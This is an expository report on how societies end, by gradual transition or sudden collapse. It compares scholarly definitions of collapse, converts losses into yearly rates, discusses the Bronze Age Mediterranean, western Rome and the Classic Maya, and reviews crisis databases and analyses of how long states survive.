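# How civilisations change their systems: gradual transition and sudden collapse in historical and modelled societies

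## What counts as collapse, what counts as transition, and how fast is sudden

Societal collapse is the rapid loss of much of a society's political and economic organisation. Archaeologists, historians, economists, ecologists and mathematical modellers study it alongside gentler endings, because an arrangement that cannot continue may also give way to reform or wind down over generations. The central question is which of these happens and why.

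A system that cannot continue will stop, but it may do so gradually or suddenly. Suppose a village cuts 50 cartloads of timber a year from a forest that holds 1,000 and grows back 20. The stock shrinks by 30 a year and runs out in about 33 years, so cutting at that rate will end, but the arithmetic does not determine how. The villagers might agree in the tenth year to cut only 20 cartloads a year. They might move away, one family at a time. Or they might keep cutting 50 a year until the timber runs out, and then all face the cold at once.

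An economic system is the way people produce goods, divide them up and decide who controls land, labour and tools. It is unsustainable when it uses up something it needs faster than nature or people replace it. A transition is a change from one economic or political system to another without a large loss of population, output or order.

Complexity is the number of specialised roles, levels of administration and connections through which a society works. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter notes that a hunter-gatherer society has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. Tainter treats complexity as a continuous scale, so villages as well as empires can lose it.

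Feedback is an effect that returns to strengthen or weaken its own cause. *Theories and Models* (Roman 2023) illustrates it with population and food. More people eat more, which leaves less food and brings the population back down. This is negative feedback, which steadies a system. If more people also means more inventions and so bigger harvests, growth leads to further growth, which is positive feedback. Positive feedback can also be harmful, as when a government that loses revenue pays fewer soldiers, loses provinces, and so loses more revenue.

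### Competing definitions

Later writers most often cite Tainter's definition of collapse: "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Rapid" means within a few decades, and Tainter classes anything slower or milder as weakness and decline. "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or had been moving towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes Charlemagne's empire, which he considers an unsuccessful attempt at empire-building. This report uses "collapse" in a similar sense, to mean a large loss of political and economic complexity within a few decades.

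The Cambridge archaeologist Colin Renfrew defined collapse with something more like a checklist, which the ecologists Cumming and Peterson summarise in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* as the loss or near-loss of central administration, the elite and the centralised economy, together with a shift in settlement and a fall in population. For Tainter, a fall in population typically accompanies collapse but is not part of the definition.

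Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse* (2005) puts population first. In *Introducing Collapse* (2017), the archaeologist Guy Middleton compares rival definitions and quotes Diamond's, which requires a drastic fall in population, complexity, or both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. A fall in population alone is enough, and Diamond gives no figure for how quickly it must happen. The social scientist Luke Kemp also includes the loss of a shared identity and of public order.

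Which cases count as collapse depends on the definition. Diamond pictures the end of the medieval Norse settlements in Greenland as sudden and violent, with starving people pouring into the church estate at Gardar to slaughter the last cattle. Middleton replies that this was not a collapse in Tainter's sense, because the settlements were two small outposts of a Norse society that continued elsewhere. Recent research also suggests that the inhabitants left in an orderly way. The Black Death killed perhaps half the people of fourteenth-century Europe, which meets Diamond's definition if it is read literally. It does not meet Tainter's, because the states survived.

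A definition of collapse can also be too broad. Karl Butzer and Georgina Endfield (2012) described collapse as large-scale transformation with long-term effects on such things as settlement, political structures and ideology, and they set no time limit. Middleton points out that the Christianisation of Rome and votes for women in Britain might then qualify. Both were profound changes, but a definition that groups them with the burning of a capital no longer distinguishes collapse from transition.

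### What fell, how far, how fast, and did it recover?

Much of the quarrelling comes from packing these four questions into one word.

Middleton lists five things that writers describe as collapsing: single communities, political units, cultures, wider systems of trade and contact, and populations. One can collapse without the others. Mesopotamian states rose and fell for more than two thousand years while scribes kept writing cuneiform, which may have lasted until the third century AD. Spain, France and Britain lost world empires, but Tainter notes that their administrations at home did not collapse.

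Scholars disagree about whether Old Kingdom Egypt, the state that built the great pyramids, collapsed. Tainter dates its collapse to 2181 BC and cites records of looting, famine and strife between districts. In *Collapse?*, a 2010 report in Science from a Cambridge conference, the Egyptologist Miroslav Barta said "there was no collapse". He argued that power had been moving to the regions for centuries, that copper still came in from abroad, and that the peasants may never have noticed. John Baines of Oxford called the gradual view more or less the consensus. Harvey Weiss of Yale, who blames drought, answered that it is hard to eat when there is no food. They all accept that the unified state disappeared, but differ over how long it took and how much else disappeared with it.

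Cumming and Peterson want researchers to set a threshold for collapse in advance by stating what defines a system and how much of that it can lose and still be the same system. A landscape, for instance, might stop being forested when trees cover less than 45 per cent of it, the point at which random clearing leaves the woodland more disconnected than connected. They leave complexity out of their definition because researchers often cannot measure it, which is a fair objection to Tainter. They admit that their own method also has a drawback, since what counts as the system's identity depends on what the observer cares about.

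The size of the political loss is also a poor guide to severity, or how much people lost in lives, health, homes and way of life. Middleton reports that many archaeologists think that, at least in some respects, collapse often hit elites hardest and peasant farmers least. The Black Death left kings in place even though it was one of the most severe events known.

Recovery times vary just as widely. In Egypt, order began to return in 2131 BC, fifty years after Tainter's date for the collapse. China stayed divided for five and a half centuries after its Western Zhou rulers fell in 771 BC, and Confucius and the rival schools of classical Chinese philosophy date from that period. Parts of the Mesopotamian plain, where cities had once been concentrated, were inhabited mostly by nomads until modern times. Cumming and Peterson count a loss as collapse only if it lasts longer than a generation or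 much longer than the system's usual fluctuations.

### The arithmetic of speed

For speed, Cumming and Peterson propose less than one human generation, about 25 years. Tainter allows a few decades. It helps to turn such limits into yearly rates. If a society loses a fraction L of something over T years, the steady yearly loss r that produces this is

r = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/T)

A population that loses 75 per cent of its people at a constant rate shrinks by about 4.5 per cent a year if the loss takes 30 years, 1.4 per cent if it takes 100 and 0.5 per cent if it takes 300. A 75 per cent loss is two halvings, so the population halves every 15, 50 or 150 years respectively. A village of 200 people loses nine in the first year at the fastest rate and one at the slowest.

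The same formula, applied to losses that often appear in discussions of collapse, gives these averages:

| What fell | Loss | Time | Average loss per year | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled area, southern Mesopotamia, after about 2000 BC | 77% | about 1,000 years | 0.15% | Tainter |
| Settled area, Mesopotamian plain, to the 11th or 12th century AD | 94% | 500 years | 0.6% | Tainter |
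| Population, US Southwest, AD 1250–1450 | up to 75% | 150–200 years | 0.7–0.9% | Science |
| Population, Detroit, from 1950 | 60% | 60 years | 1.5% | Cumming and Peterson |
| Population, lowland Maya of Guatemala, about AD 790–890 | over 90% | 100 years | over 2.3% | Cumming and Peterson |
| Tax revenue, parts of the Mesopotamian plain, 7th–10th centuries AD | 90% or more | under a lifetime (here 70 years) | over 3% | Tainter |

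None of these rates reaches 4.5 per cent a year. The closest is the fall in a government's income, in the same region and broadly the same centuries as the second row, where settlement shrank by 0.6 per cent a year. A government's income can therefore collapse while settlement around it only declines. Detroit lost people faster than the Southwest did, mostly because they moved to where the work was.

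The timing in the first row is uncertain. Cumming and Peterson cite a 40 per cent drop in settlements and a 70 per cent drop in settled area as results of "the Akkadian collapse", the fall of an empire around 2150 BC. Tainter gives almost the same figures, 40 and 77 per cent, but for the period after a later dynasty, spread over "the next millennium or so". These look like the same losses. If they are, they happened about thirty times more slowly than in a 30-year collapse of similar size.

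A decline that looks slow over the long term can still be fast within one lifetime. The archaeologist Randall McGuire told Science that the emptying of the Southwest was a slow process, and wondered whether the Hohokam, the canal-builders of the Phoenix basin, were even aware of a collapse. At the rates in the table, someone who lived to sixty would have seen the region lose between a third and two-fifths of its people, and would probably have noticed the decline.

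Whether a collapse counts as sudden also depends on the date from which it is measured. *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay that proposes a rival theory, objects that many of Tainter's own examples do not fit the limit of a few decades. By Tainter's account of the Western Zhou, for example, the royal house was losing power as early as 934 BC, and invaders sacked the capital in 771. The decline took 163 years if counted from the first date, but was sudden if counted from the eve of the sack. Tainter could answer that a long weakening may come before a quick break, which is often plausible, but the definition gives no rule for telling where the weakening ends and the collapse begins.

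### What the evidence can date

Excavation and field survey show which buildings people burned, repaired or abandoned, and how many settlements they occupied. Texts can supply names, years and motives, but officials often wrote them, and they tend to stop when the government offices close, as Hittite records did in Anatolia near the end of the thirteenth century BC. Databases of past states allow comparison across many endings, provided someone has first chosen a start and an end date for each state. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a real society met them.

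How precisely researchers can measure the speed of a change depends on how precisely they can date it. Tree rings can give the exact year in which a builder felled the tree for a roof beam. Pottery styles change slowly, so a phase dated by them often spans half a century or more. Where wood has not survived, pottery may be most of the dating evidence.

Coarse dating can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that people abandon a valley of fifty villages over a century, one village every two years, and use the same style of pottery throughout. A surveyor finds that style at all fifty sites and the next style at none. A chart of the survey shows the number of villages falling from fifty to zero in a single step between one pottery phase and the next.

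Dating errors can also make a sudden collapse look gradual. Radiocarbon dates commonly carry an uncertainty of several decades. An uncertainty of fifty years either side usually means that about a third of dates miss the true year by more than fifty years. With dates like these, the chart would show a decline lasting a century or two even if an army had burned all fifty villages in one summer.

Real counts leave the same doubt about speed. Tainter gives the number of occupied settlements in Mycenaean Greece as 320 in the thirteenth century BC, 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. The first drop could have been a steady loss of 0.9 per cent a year over a hundred years or 8.6 per cent a year over a single decade, and counts by century cannot show which. The archaeologist Paul Fish told Science that the dates for the final years of the Hohokam are likewise too poor to show how quickly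 that society declined.

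## Three much-studied endings: the Bronze Age Mediterranean, western Rome and the Classic Maya

Mycenaean Greece shrank from 320 occupied settlements to 40 in two centuries. This was part of a wider disruption between about 1220 and 1170 BC, when palaces and cities burned from Greece to the borders of Egypt. Scholars have studied two other endings at least as much: the end of the western Roman Empire in the fifth century AD, and the end of the Classic Maya kingdoms of Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, which began in the eighth. They still argue over whether to call these three endings collapses.

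### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC

In the thirteenth century BC a few large kingdoms, including Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and the Hittite Empire in Anatolia, fought and traded with one another. Their armies needed bronze, an alloy of copper and tin. The two metals rarely occur in the same place, so making bronze required long-distance trade (Bret Devereaux, *Collections*, A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry, 2026). Greece and Crete, at the edge of this system, had smaller palaces where clerks listed flocks, rations and metal on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B.

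Most of the evidence for what happened next is physical. Excavators look for a destruction layer, a band of ash or rubble indicating that a building burned or was pulled down. In the usual account, a wave of destruction began in the Aegean, crossed Anatolia, moved down the coast of Syria and Palestine and reached Egypt. Devereaux suspects that the order was often messier. Many places along this supposed route escaped destruction, and some hardly declined at all. At Tiryns in southern Greece, the palace fell, but the town around it declined later or more slowly.

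The list of destroyed cities has also shrunk. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies at the End of the Bronze Age* (2023), the archaeologist Jesse Millek re-examined 153 destructions that earlier writers had dated to around 1200 BC and rejected 94 of them, because the date was wrong, the evidence was weak or the destruction had never happened. The remaining 59 are still a large number for half a century.

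The Hittite Empire disappeared, and its capital, Hattusa, ended up empty and burned. Ugarit, a rich port on the Syrian coast, burned in about 1185 BC and nobody rebuilt it. In Greece the palaces disappeared, along with the Linear B script. Only palace clerks seem to have used it, to keep accounts, so without the palaces nobody had a reason to learn it. Greeks did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, around 800 BC.

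Other states survived. Egypt fought off seaborne attackers in about 1177 BC and kept its kings and its writing, though it soon lost its possessions abroad. Assyria and Babylonia continued, and a branch of the Hittite royal family went on ruling at Carchemish in northern Syria. The Phoenician ports of Tyre, Sidon and Byblos later built a trading network that reached the Atlantic. In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), the archaeologist Eric Cline ranks the Phoenicians and Cypriots as the most successful at adapting and the Hittites of Anatolia as among the least successful.

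In his earlier book, *1177 B.C.* (2014), Cline blames a combination of causes. As an essay in Aeon summarises it, trade made the region prosperous but also set up a row of dominoes, which earthquakes, war, climatic change and revolts knocked down. The climatic change now has good dates. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* cites juniper tree rings and carbon isotopes as evidence of a drought of several years at the end of the Hittite Empire. Sturt Manning and colleagues, who published the tree-ring study in 2023, dated the worst of it to about 1198 to 1196 BC.

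The domino argument does not easily explain why the Phoenician ports and Cyprus, which lived by trade, came through best. Dependence on trade may have spread the damage, but it does not predict which places survived, since Ugarit also lived by trade and vanished.

### Western Rome

At midnight on 24 August 410, slaves opened one of Rome's gates to an army of Visigoths, who sacked the city. The western empire lasted another 66 years, but Lawler's Science report on the Cambridge conference opens with the sack because people have so often taken it for the empire's end. In 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, and the western government lost the grain and taxes of North Africa. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed the boy emperor Romulus Augustulus and did not replace him.

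The political ending took 70 years if counted from 406, when Vandals and other groups crossed the Rhine in force, or 37 years if counted from the loss of Carthage, which is close to Tainter's "few decades". Much of the government outlasted the western emperors. Odoacer and the Gothic kings who followed ruled Italy through Roman officials, the Senate went on meeting, and the west still had consuls in 534. The eastern half of the empire, governed from Constantinople, lasted until 1453.

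In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins tracks pottery, roof tiles, low-value coins and the size of cattle. Roman workshops made hard, smooth tableware in huge quantities and sold it hundreds of miles away, and excavators find it in farmhouses as well as villas. In Italy even barns had tiled roofs. Such goods depended on specialists, safe roads and customers with coins, so their disappearance is a fair measure of lost economic complexity.

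The Roman economy declined at very different times in different regions. In Britain, where Roman rule ended around 410, new coins stopped arriving, potters stopped using the wheel and builders stopped working in brick and mortared stone, all within a few decades. Ward-Perkins argues that the British economy became simpler than it had been before the Roman conquest of AD 43. Italy declined more gradually in the fifth century and suffered worse in the sixth, when the eastern emperor Justinian fought a war of nearly twenty years to reconquer it and the Lombards invaded soon afterwards. North African potters were still exporting tableware in the seventh century. Much of the eastern Mediterranean grew richer in the fifth century, while the west grew poorer.

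The material economy therefore collapsed in Britain by Tainter's time limit, but not in Italy, where the decline took too long. Change was uneven even within Britain. Lawler reports that archaeologists in the north-east of England have found post-Roman villages that kept up Roman ways while their neighbours quickly dropped Latin, Roman-style kitchenware and Roman building methods. The Cambridge archaeologist Martin Millett described a "bewildering diversity" there that grows as the system breaks down.

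The city of Rome lost most of its people through a political loss, without anyone destroying it. The state collected African grain as tax, shipped it to Rome and gave much of it away, so the city grew far beyond what the surrounding country could feed. The Vandal conquest of Africa ended those tax shipments. Common but rough estimates put the city's population at about half a million around AD 400 and fewer than 100,000 by the 530s. The average loss was about 1.2 per cent a year, slower than Detroit's after 1950.

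### The Classic Maya

A Classic Maya kingdom centred on its *k'uhul ajaw*, or holy lord, who combined religious, military and political power and displayed it in ceremonies on great plazas. In *The Collapse of the Classic Maya Kingdoms of the Southwestern Petén* (2013), the archaeologist Arthur Demarest stresses that this system ended, along with the monuments and inscriptions that served it, while Maya culture continued.

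Researchers at Tulane University mapped ruins beneath the forest with lidar, which scans the ground with lasers from the air. They estimate that 9.5 to 16 million people lived in the Maya lowlands between AD 600 and 900 (*Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows*). Over the area's 95,000 square kilometres, that is 100 to 168 people per square kilometre, a range that includes the population density of modern France.

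The trouble began in the south-west, along the Pasión river, a trade route for jade and quetzal feathers. According to Demarest, the number of nobles was growing, rival courts competed for these luxuries, and their wars became more destructive. By 730 some farmers had left their fields for places they could defend. At Dos Pilas the besieged inhabitants tore stone from their temples and palaces to build walls, but in 761 the attackers destroyed the city anyway. Refugees seem to have helped the port of Cancuén flourish for the next fifty years. Then attackers killed its king, queen and more than thirty nobles, and put most of the bodies in a sacred cistern.

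The north was still growing. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, set out the later history of Uxmal and Chichén Itzá, two large cities in the drier north of the Yucatán peninsula. Put beside Demarest's dates, theirs show how widely the endings were spread:

| Place | Part of the lowlands | What happened | Date (AD) | Dates from |
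| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dos Pilas | South-west | Attackers destroyed the capital | 761 | Demarest |
| Aguateca | South-west | Attackers overran and burned it | By 800 | Demarest |
| Cancuén | South-west | Attackers killed the court | About 800 | Demarest |
| Punta de Chimino | South-west | Moats and walls protected its people | For about another century | Demarest |
| Uxmal | North | Its political system ended | About 950 | James and colleagues |
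| Chichén Itzá | North | It declined, though some people stayed | About 1025–1050 | James and colleagues |

Dated monuments give a second measure of speed. Maya rulers had stones carved with dates in the Long Count, a running count of days, so the last date at a site suggests when its court stopped functioning. Ebert, Prufer and colleagues (2015) analysed 89 of these final dates in *Terminal Long Count Dates and the Disintegration of Classic Period Maya Polities*. They found that kingdoms contracted around seven core areas, and found no statistical evidence for the west-to-east collapse that older studies had described. In the three regions they could follow in detail, carving stopped over periods ranging from 24 to 127 years.

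Drought is the most popular explanation for the Classic Maya collapse, and the newest evidence makes it more precise but harder to apply everywhere. James and colleagues studied a stalagmite from a cave near Uxmal and Chichén Itzá. Dripping water had added a layer about a millimetre thick each year. The team drilled about a dozen samples from each layer and measured the ratio of heavy to light oxygen, which rises when less rain falls. They counted an extreme drought when the wet-season ratio stayed more than one standard deviation above average for at least three years in a row.

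They found eight such droughts between 871 and 1021. The longest ran for 13 years, from 929 to 942, while the longest in local written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten. A drought on this scale could be deadly. Historians estimate that famines after failed maize harvests in colonial times reduced the Maya population by 20 to 50 per cent.

Uxmal and its neighbours stood on fertile hills without permanent surface water and relied on reservoirs and cisterns. Their last carved dates are from the early 900s, during a period of three closely spaced droughts. Uxmal's government probably ended about eight years after the 13-year drought. Chichén Itzá recovered from the same dry decades and prospered into the late 900s, possibly because it could collect tribute over a wide area and trade for maize. It declined only in the next century, during an even longer dry period.

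The match at Uxmal is suggestive, but the length of each drought is better known than its calendar date, which may be wrong by six years either way. The best estimate puts the last carved date in the hills two years before the third drought, but the drought could have come first. The stalagmite provides no evidence about Dos Pilas, which fell 110 years before the stalagmite's earliest dated layer formed.

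In the south-west, however, traces of people and fire at Itzan, a Maya centre in the same region as Dos Pilas, dropped abruptly between about AD 810 and 950, with no sign of a local drought. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, found this in lake-bed mud, using a compound from human faeces to track population, soot for burning and hydrogen in leaf wax for rainfall. At Lake Salpetén, 95 kilometres away, the same leaf-wax method shows far larger swings in climate.

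The samples from Itzan are 50 to 100 years apart, so they could miss a 13-year drought but probably not a dry century. Gwinneth and colleagues suggest that drought elsewhere may have affected Itzan indirectly, through war, displaced people and disrupted trade. This is plausible, though they have no direct evidence for it. It is also hard to reconcile with the confident claim of Harvey Weiss, who told Lawler that "mushy 1960s multicausality collapses" in the face of modern climate data.

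Dry periods may have helped Maya cities to grow. The anthropologist Douglas Kennett, who modelled the cities' rise with colleagues, told UC Santa Barbara that they expanded through a combination of worsening climate, conflict and the advantages of large shared investments in farming. Claire Ebert, who worked on the same study, told Pittwire (2025) that wet or dry conditions alone do not explain why cities rise and decline.

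Many aspects of Maya society survived the collapse. *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* describes later Maya centres with large populations and more collective government, and Popular Science puts the number of Maya people living today at over six million. But Turner and Sabloff (2012), in *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands*, found that the population of the old heartland never recovered, even after the forest had largely grown back.

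### Fall or transformation

Historians have argued for half a century over whether such endings were falls or transformations. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) did much to establish the view that Rome was transformed. Brown covers the Mediterranean world from about AD 150 to 750 and writes mostly about religion, art and ideas, which changed profoundly and creatively. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee made a similar case for other societies in *Questioning Collapse* (2009), an essay collection directed largely at Jared Diamond. Its contributors emphasise that peoples whom popular books describe as vanished have living descendants.

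Ward-Perkins objects that "transformation" makes invasion and impoverishment sound painless. But much of the disagreement arises because historians are describing different things. Brown draws heavily on evidence from the east, where the economy was still strong, and a new kind of monastery could develop there while Britain lost its pottery industry. Similarly, the survival of a people does not show whether their ancestors' cities collapsed.

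Much of the Maya dispute likewise comes from researchers working in different places, and both sides can be right about their own sites. Elizabeth Graham, who digs at Lamanai and Tipu in Belize, told Lawler that there is "not a blip" in occupation there. Populations look steady, people maintained their terraces, and the skeletons show no increase in poor diet. Stephen Houston, who works inland in northern Guatemala, said that "there absolutely is a collapse" in that area.

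Considering elites, farmers and the enslaved separately resolves more of the disagreement. Rulers usually had the most to lose, and the royal family of Cancuén lost everything. People just below the top sometimes did well. For example, landowning Roman families in Gaul supplied bishops to the new kingdoms. In Greece, the palace king's title, *wanax*, dropped out of political use, while *basileus*, the word for a local official, became the ordinary word for a king.

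The evidence on how farmers fared conflicts. Ward-Perkins argues convincingly that good pots and tiled roofs had reached ordinary households, so their loss did not affect only the elite. But Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) found from skeletons that average heights in Europe stagnated under the Roman Empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. Height reflects food and disease in childhood, so this is evidence against a simple decline in rural living conditions. Migration of taller people from the north may account for some of the rise. The rest is consistent with fewer people, more livestock per head and lighter taxes, and families could well have eaten better even as their pottery got worse.

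Some farmers also fared better than others. According to *Classic Maya landscape adaptation, agricultural productivity, and political dynamics* (2025), an increasingly variable climate drove people off the rain-fed hillsides of the upper Belize River valley between the ninth and eleventh centuries, while households on the river's floodplain appeared to thrive.

Enslaved people are the hardest group to trace through these collapses. The Aeon essay cites the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that early states held much of their population in bondage, so the end of a state could be a release. Some of Rome's slaves evidently agreed, since the historian Zosimus wrote that many left to join the Visigoths during an earlier siege. Yet the law codes of the Visigoths and Franks still treated slaves as property, so the fall of the empire did not end slavery. At Pylos in Greece, Linear B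 tablets list rations for several hundred women who ground grain and made cloth, some of them probably captives. Fire destroyed the palace in about 1180 BC, and nobody knows whether the women went free, starved or were taken by new masters.

*The Social Burden of Resilience* points out that the burden of keeping a system going usually falls unevenly on different classes. A state that survives a crisis by demanding more from its peasants would count as a success in a list of surviving states, though the peasants might not see it as one.

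The dispute remains when it comes to population. The interior of the Maya lowlands lost most of its people, over 90 per cent in a century by the estimate Cumming and Peterson cite. Houston says people "voted with their feet", and many surely moved north or to the coast. But if numbers at Lamanai and Tipu stayed constant, those towns cannot have absorbed a large share of them.

Slightly higher death rates could account for much of the rest. The Aeon essay, which argues that collapse is often mild, describes the Maya ending as protracted and fairly mild, with mortality rising by 10 to 15 per cent over three centuries. If a steady population has 40 births and 40 deaths a year for every thousand people, and deaths rise by that proportion to between 44 and 46, the population shrinks by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent a year. After three hundred years it has lost between 70 and 84 per cent of its people, although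 no single year need have looked like a disaster.

### Decline in steps

A collapse can also be described as a series of short crises that interrupt long periods of stability or partial recovery, a pattern between a single crash and a smooth decline. The best Maya evidence for this pattern comes from Ceibal in Guatemala, where Takeshi Inomata and colleagues obtained 154 radiocarbon dates, then the most from any Maya site. *Archaeologists Uncover New Clues to Maya Collapse* (Blue 2017) reports that this precise chronology showed "waves of collapse", where a less precise one might have suggested a gradual decline. Small waves of war and political trouble came first, followed by a major one in which people abandoned many centres, then recovery in some places and another collapse.

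The same pattern had occurred at Ceibal in the second century AD. Demarest argues that after that crisis farmers took more care over erosion and fallow land, and by the sixth century most of the affected regions were flourishing again. The south did not recover after the ninth century. Trade had moved to the coasts, and the thin soils of the interior were poorly suited to producing the bulk goods that the new trading states wanted. A step down therefore does not necessarily lead to a final decline, and people living through one could not have known whether it would.

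Italy suffered sharp blows with the sack of Rome in 410 and the loss of Africa in 439, but the Gothic king Theoderic gave it a generation of relative peace from 493 to 526. The worst destruction came afterwards, in Justinian's war. In Greece, too, the decline continued after the palaces burned. Tainter's counts imply that the number of occupied settlements fell by 59 per cent between the thirteenth and twelfth centuries BC and by 69 per cent between the twelfth and eleventh, so the larger proportional loss came after most of the palaces had gone.

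The speed of a collapse is harder to state in a single number when the collapse happens in steps. Suppose a population halves in ten years, holds steady for forty, halves again in ten, holds for another forty and halves a third time in ten. After 110 years an eighth of it remains. The average loss is 1.9 per cent a year, too slow to count as a collapse within a few decades, but during each crisis the population shrank by 6.7 per cent a year. Whether the loss looks like a gradual decline or a sudden collapse therefore depends on the period over which it is measured.

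Scholars who favour gradual endings often accept this unevenness. In Brandeis University's *How Did Ancient Maya Civilization End?*, the archaeologists Charles Golden and Andrew Scherer describe the Maya case as a process in fits and starts, with different causes in different places. They and their co-authors called the end of a kingdom "a drawn-out whisper rather than a noisy flash". Inomata's waves at Ceibal were more violent, since someone burned the royal palace.

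Almost any irregular decline can look like a series of steps in hindsight, and radiocarbon dates add to the risk of seeing steps that didn't happen. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied over the centuries, so the curve that converts measurements into calendar years has bends and flat stretches, which can bunch dates together or spread them apart. A steady decline could then produce a chart with false crises and recoveries. At Ceibal, the excavators could also check their dates against pottery and the sequence of building layers, which makes the waves there more credible than a pattern drawn from radiocarbon alone.

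## What large samples of past states and crises show

Scholars know a great deal about Mycenae, western Rome and the Maya kingdoms because those societies ended dramatically. Daniel Hoyer, a historian who works with large databases, told the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna that his colleagues "typically focus on dramatic collapses and violent revolutions". This focus makes it hard to judge what causes collapse. Suppose that 100 kingdoms suffer a severe drought and ten of them collapse. A scholar who reads only about those ten will find a drought before every collapse and may conclude that drought destroys kingdoms, even though the other 90 survived one.

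Researchers usually address this by studying a larger sample and asking the same questions about every case. This helps a good deal, though the larger samples have selection problems too.

### The Crisis Database

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, describe 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. Their Crisis Database is part of Seshat, a databank of past societies. They define a crisis as a period of high stress in which institutions might fail, whether or not they do, so the database includes both the French Revolution and Japan's Meiji Restoration.

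For each crisis the team recorded which of 15 harmful outcomes occurred, including population decline, epidemic, civil war, conquest, the break-up of the state and the assassination of a ruler. The outcomes were uncorrelated, so knowing that a crisis involved civil war, for example, is little help in predicting whether it also involved an epidemic. In an earlier version of the paper, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) also tried to predict the outcomes from a society's territory, religion, administration and date, with little success. They concluded that there is no typical crisis. If they are right, a society that suffers one kind of breakdown will not necessarily suffer the others.

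*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) scores the severity of each crisis from 0 to 15 by adding up its outcomes. The scores form a rough bell shape, with most crises in the middle. The paper reports that the vast majority of crises led to massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or worse.

The scores would form a bell shape even if the outcomes were uncorrelated. If each of the 15 outcomes independently had a 30 per cent chance of happening, the average crisis would score 4.5, about nine in ten would score between two and seven, and only 3.5 per cent would score zero or one. Mild crises would therefore be rare even if nothing pushed strained societies towards the worst outcomes. A few would still occur by chance, which may explain some of the four that Hoyer and colleagues attribute to reform.

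About half of the crises involved civil war, but only about one in twenty ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, although some took less than a year and others more than two centuries. So the most common result was a generation or so of serious trouble without collapse, which fits neither gradual transition nor sudden collapse.

The severity score itself deserves some suspicion. Here are six entries from Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the database's public list of outcomes, with inferred outcomes counted as if they were certain:

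| Crisis | Dates | Occurred | Did not occur | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic Maya collapse | AD 800–900 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Hohokam collapse | AD 1350–1450 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Teotihuacan, Mexico | AD 500–600 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| End of the Western Han, China | 11 BC–AD 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Cahokia, Illinois | AD 1200–1250 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Monte Albán, Mexico | AD 900–1000 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The Hohokam and the Western Han both score three, though the events were not equally severe in any ordinary sense. The Hohokam abandoned their settlements. In China, the regent Wang Mang had one emperor poisoned, survived several revolts and took the throne, with no recorded fall in population.

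Much of the problem is missing evidence. The Hohokam left no written records, so nobody knows whether they had an uprising or a civil war. Counting "unknown" as "no" can make societies with historians look more troubled than societies without them. Gaps and errors also weaken correlations, so the real outcomes may have been more closely linked than the recorded ones.

The score also seems to mix severity with speed. One of the 15 outcomes, "century plus", apparently marks crises that lasted a hundred years or more. If so, a slow crisis scores one point more than a quick one that did the same damage.

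In the Hohokam entry, "collapse" refers to the population, which is closer to Diamond's meaning than to Tainter's. The state at Monte Albán broke into 15 to 20 smaller ones while the valley's population rose to its highest level yet. Seshat lists that as fragmentation without collapse, so the figure of one in twenty may exclude some political collapses in Tainter's sense.

### Do states grow old?

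Another approach is to compare how long states lasted, whether or not they had a famous crisis. Researchers do this with survival analysis, which doctors also use to study deaths and engineers use to study machine failures. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a state that has lasted until now will end in the next year.

In one hypothetical group of 1,000 states, every state has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year, however old it is. In a second group of the same size, the yearly chance is 0.2 per cent during a state's first century, 0.5 per cent during its second and 0.8 per cent during its third.

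| Age in years | States left, constant risk | States left, rising risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 606 | 819 |
| 200 | 367 | 496 |
| 300 | 222 | 222 |

Both groups have 222 states left after three centuries, but they lost states at different rates along the way. With constant risk, a state always has a 61 per cent chance of surviving another century. With rising risk, something weakens states as they age, so the chance falls from 82 per cent for a new state to 45 per cent for one aged 200.

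In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They studied 324 premodern states and compared the result with 291 societies in the Seshat database. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

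The levelling-off makes the title of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) misleading. Two hundred years is roughly the average lifespan, but a 200-year-old state had about the same yearly risk of ending as a 400-year-old one.

Others think states don't age at all. Samuel Arbesman found in 2011, in a sample of about forty ancient empires, that an empire's risk of ending did not change with its age. Sivadas reports in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* that Anders Sandberg got the same result from several other datasets. In the title of his 2023 chapter on the subject, Sandberg asks whether collapse is "just bad luck". On this view, invasions, droughts and disputed successions would still end states, but would be as likely to end a young state as an old one.

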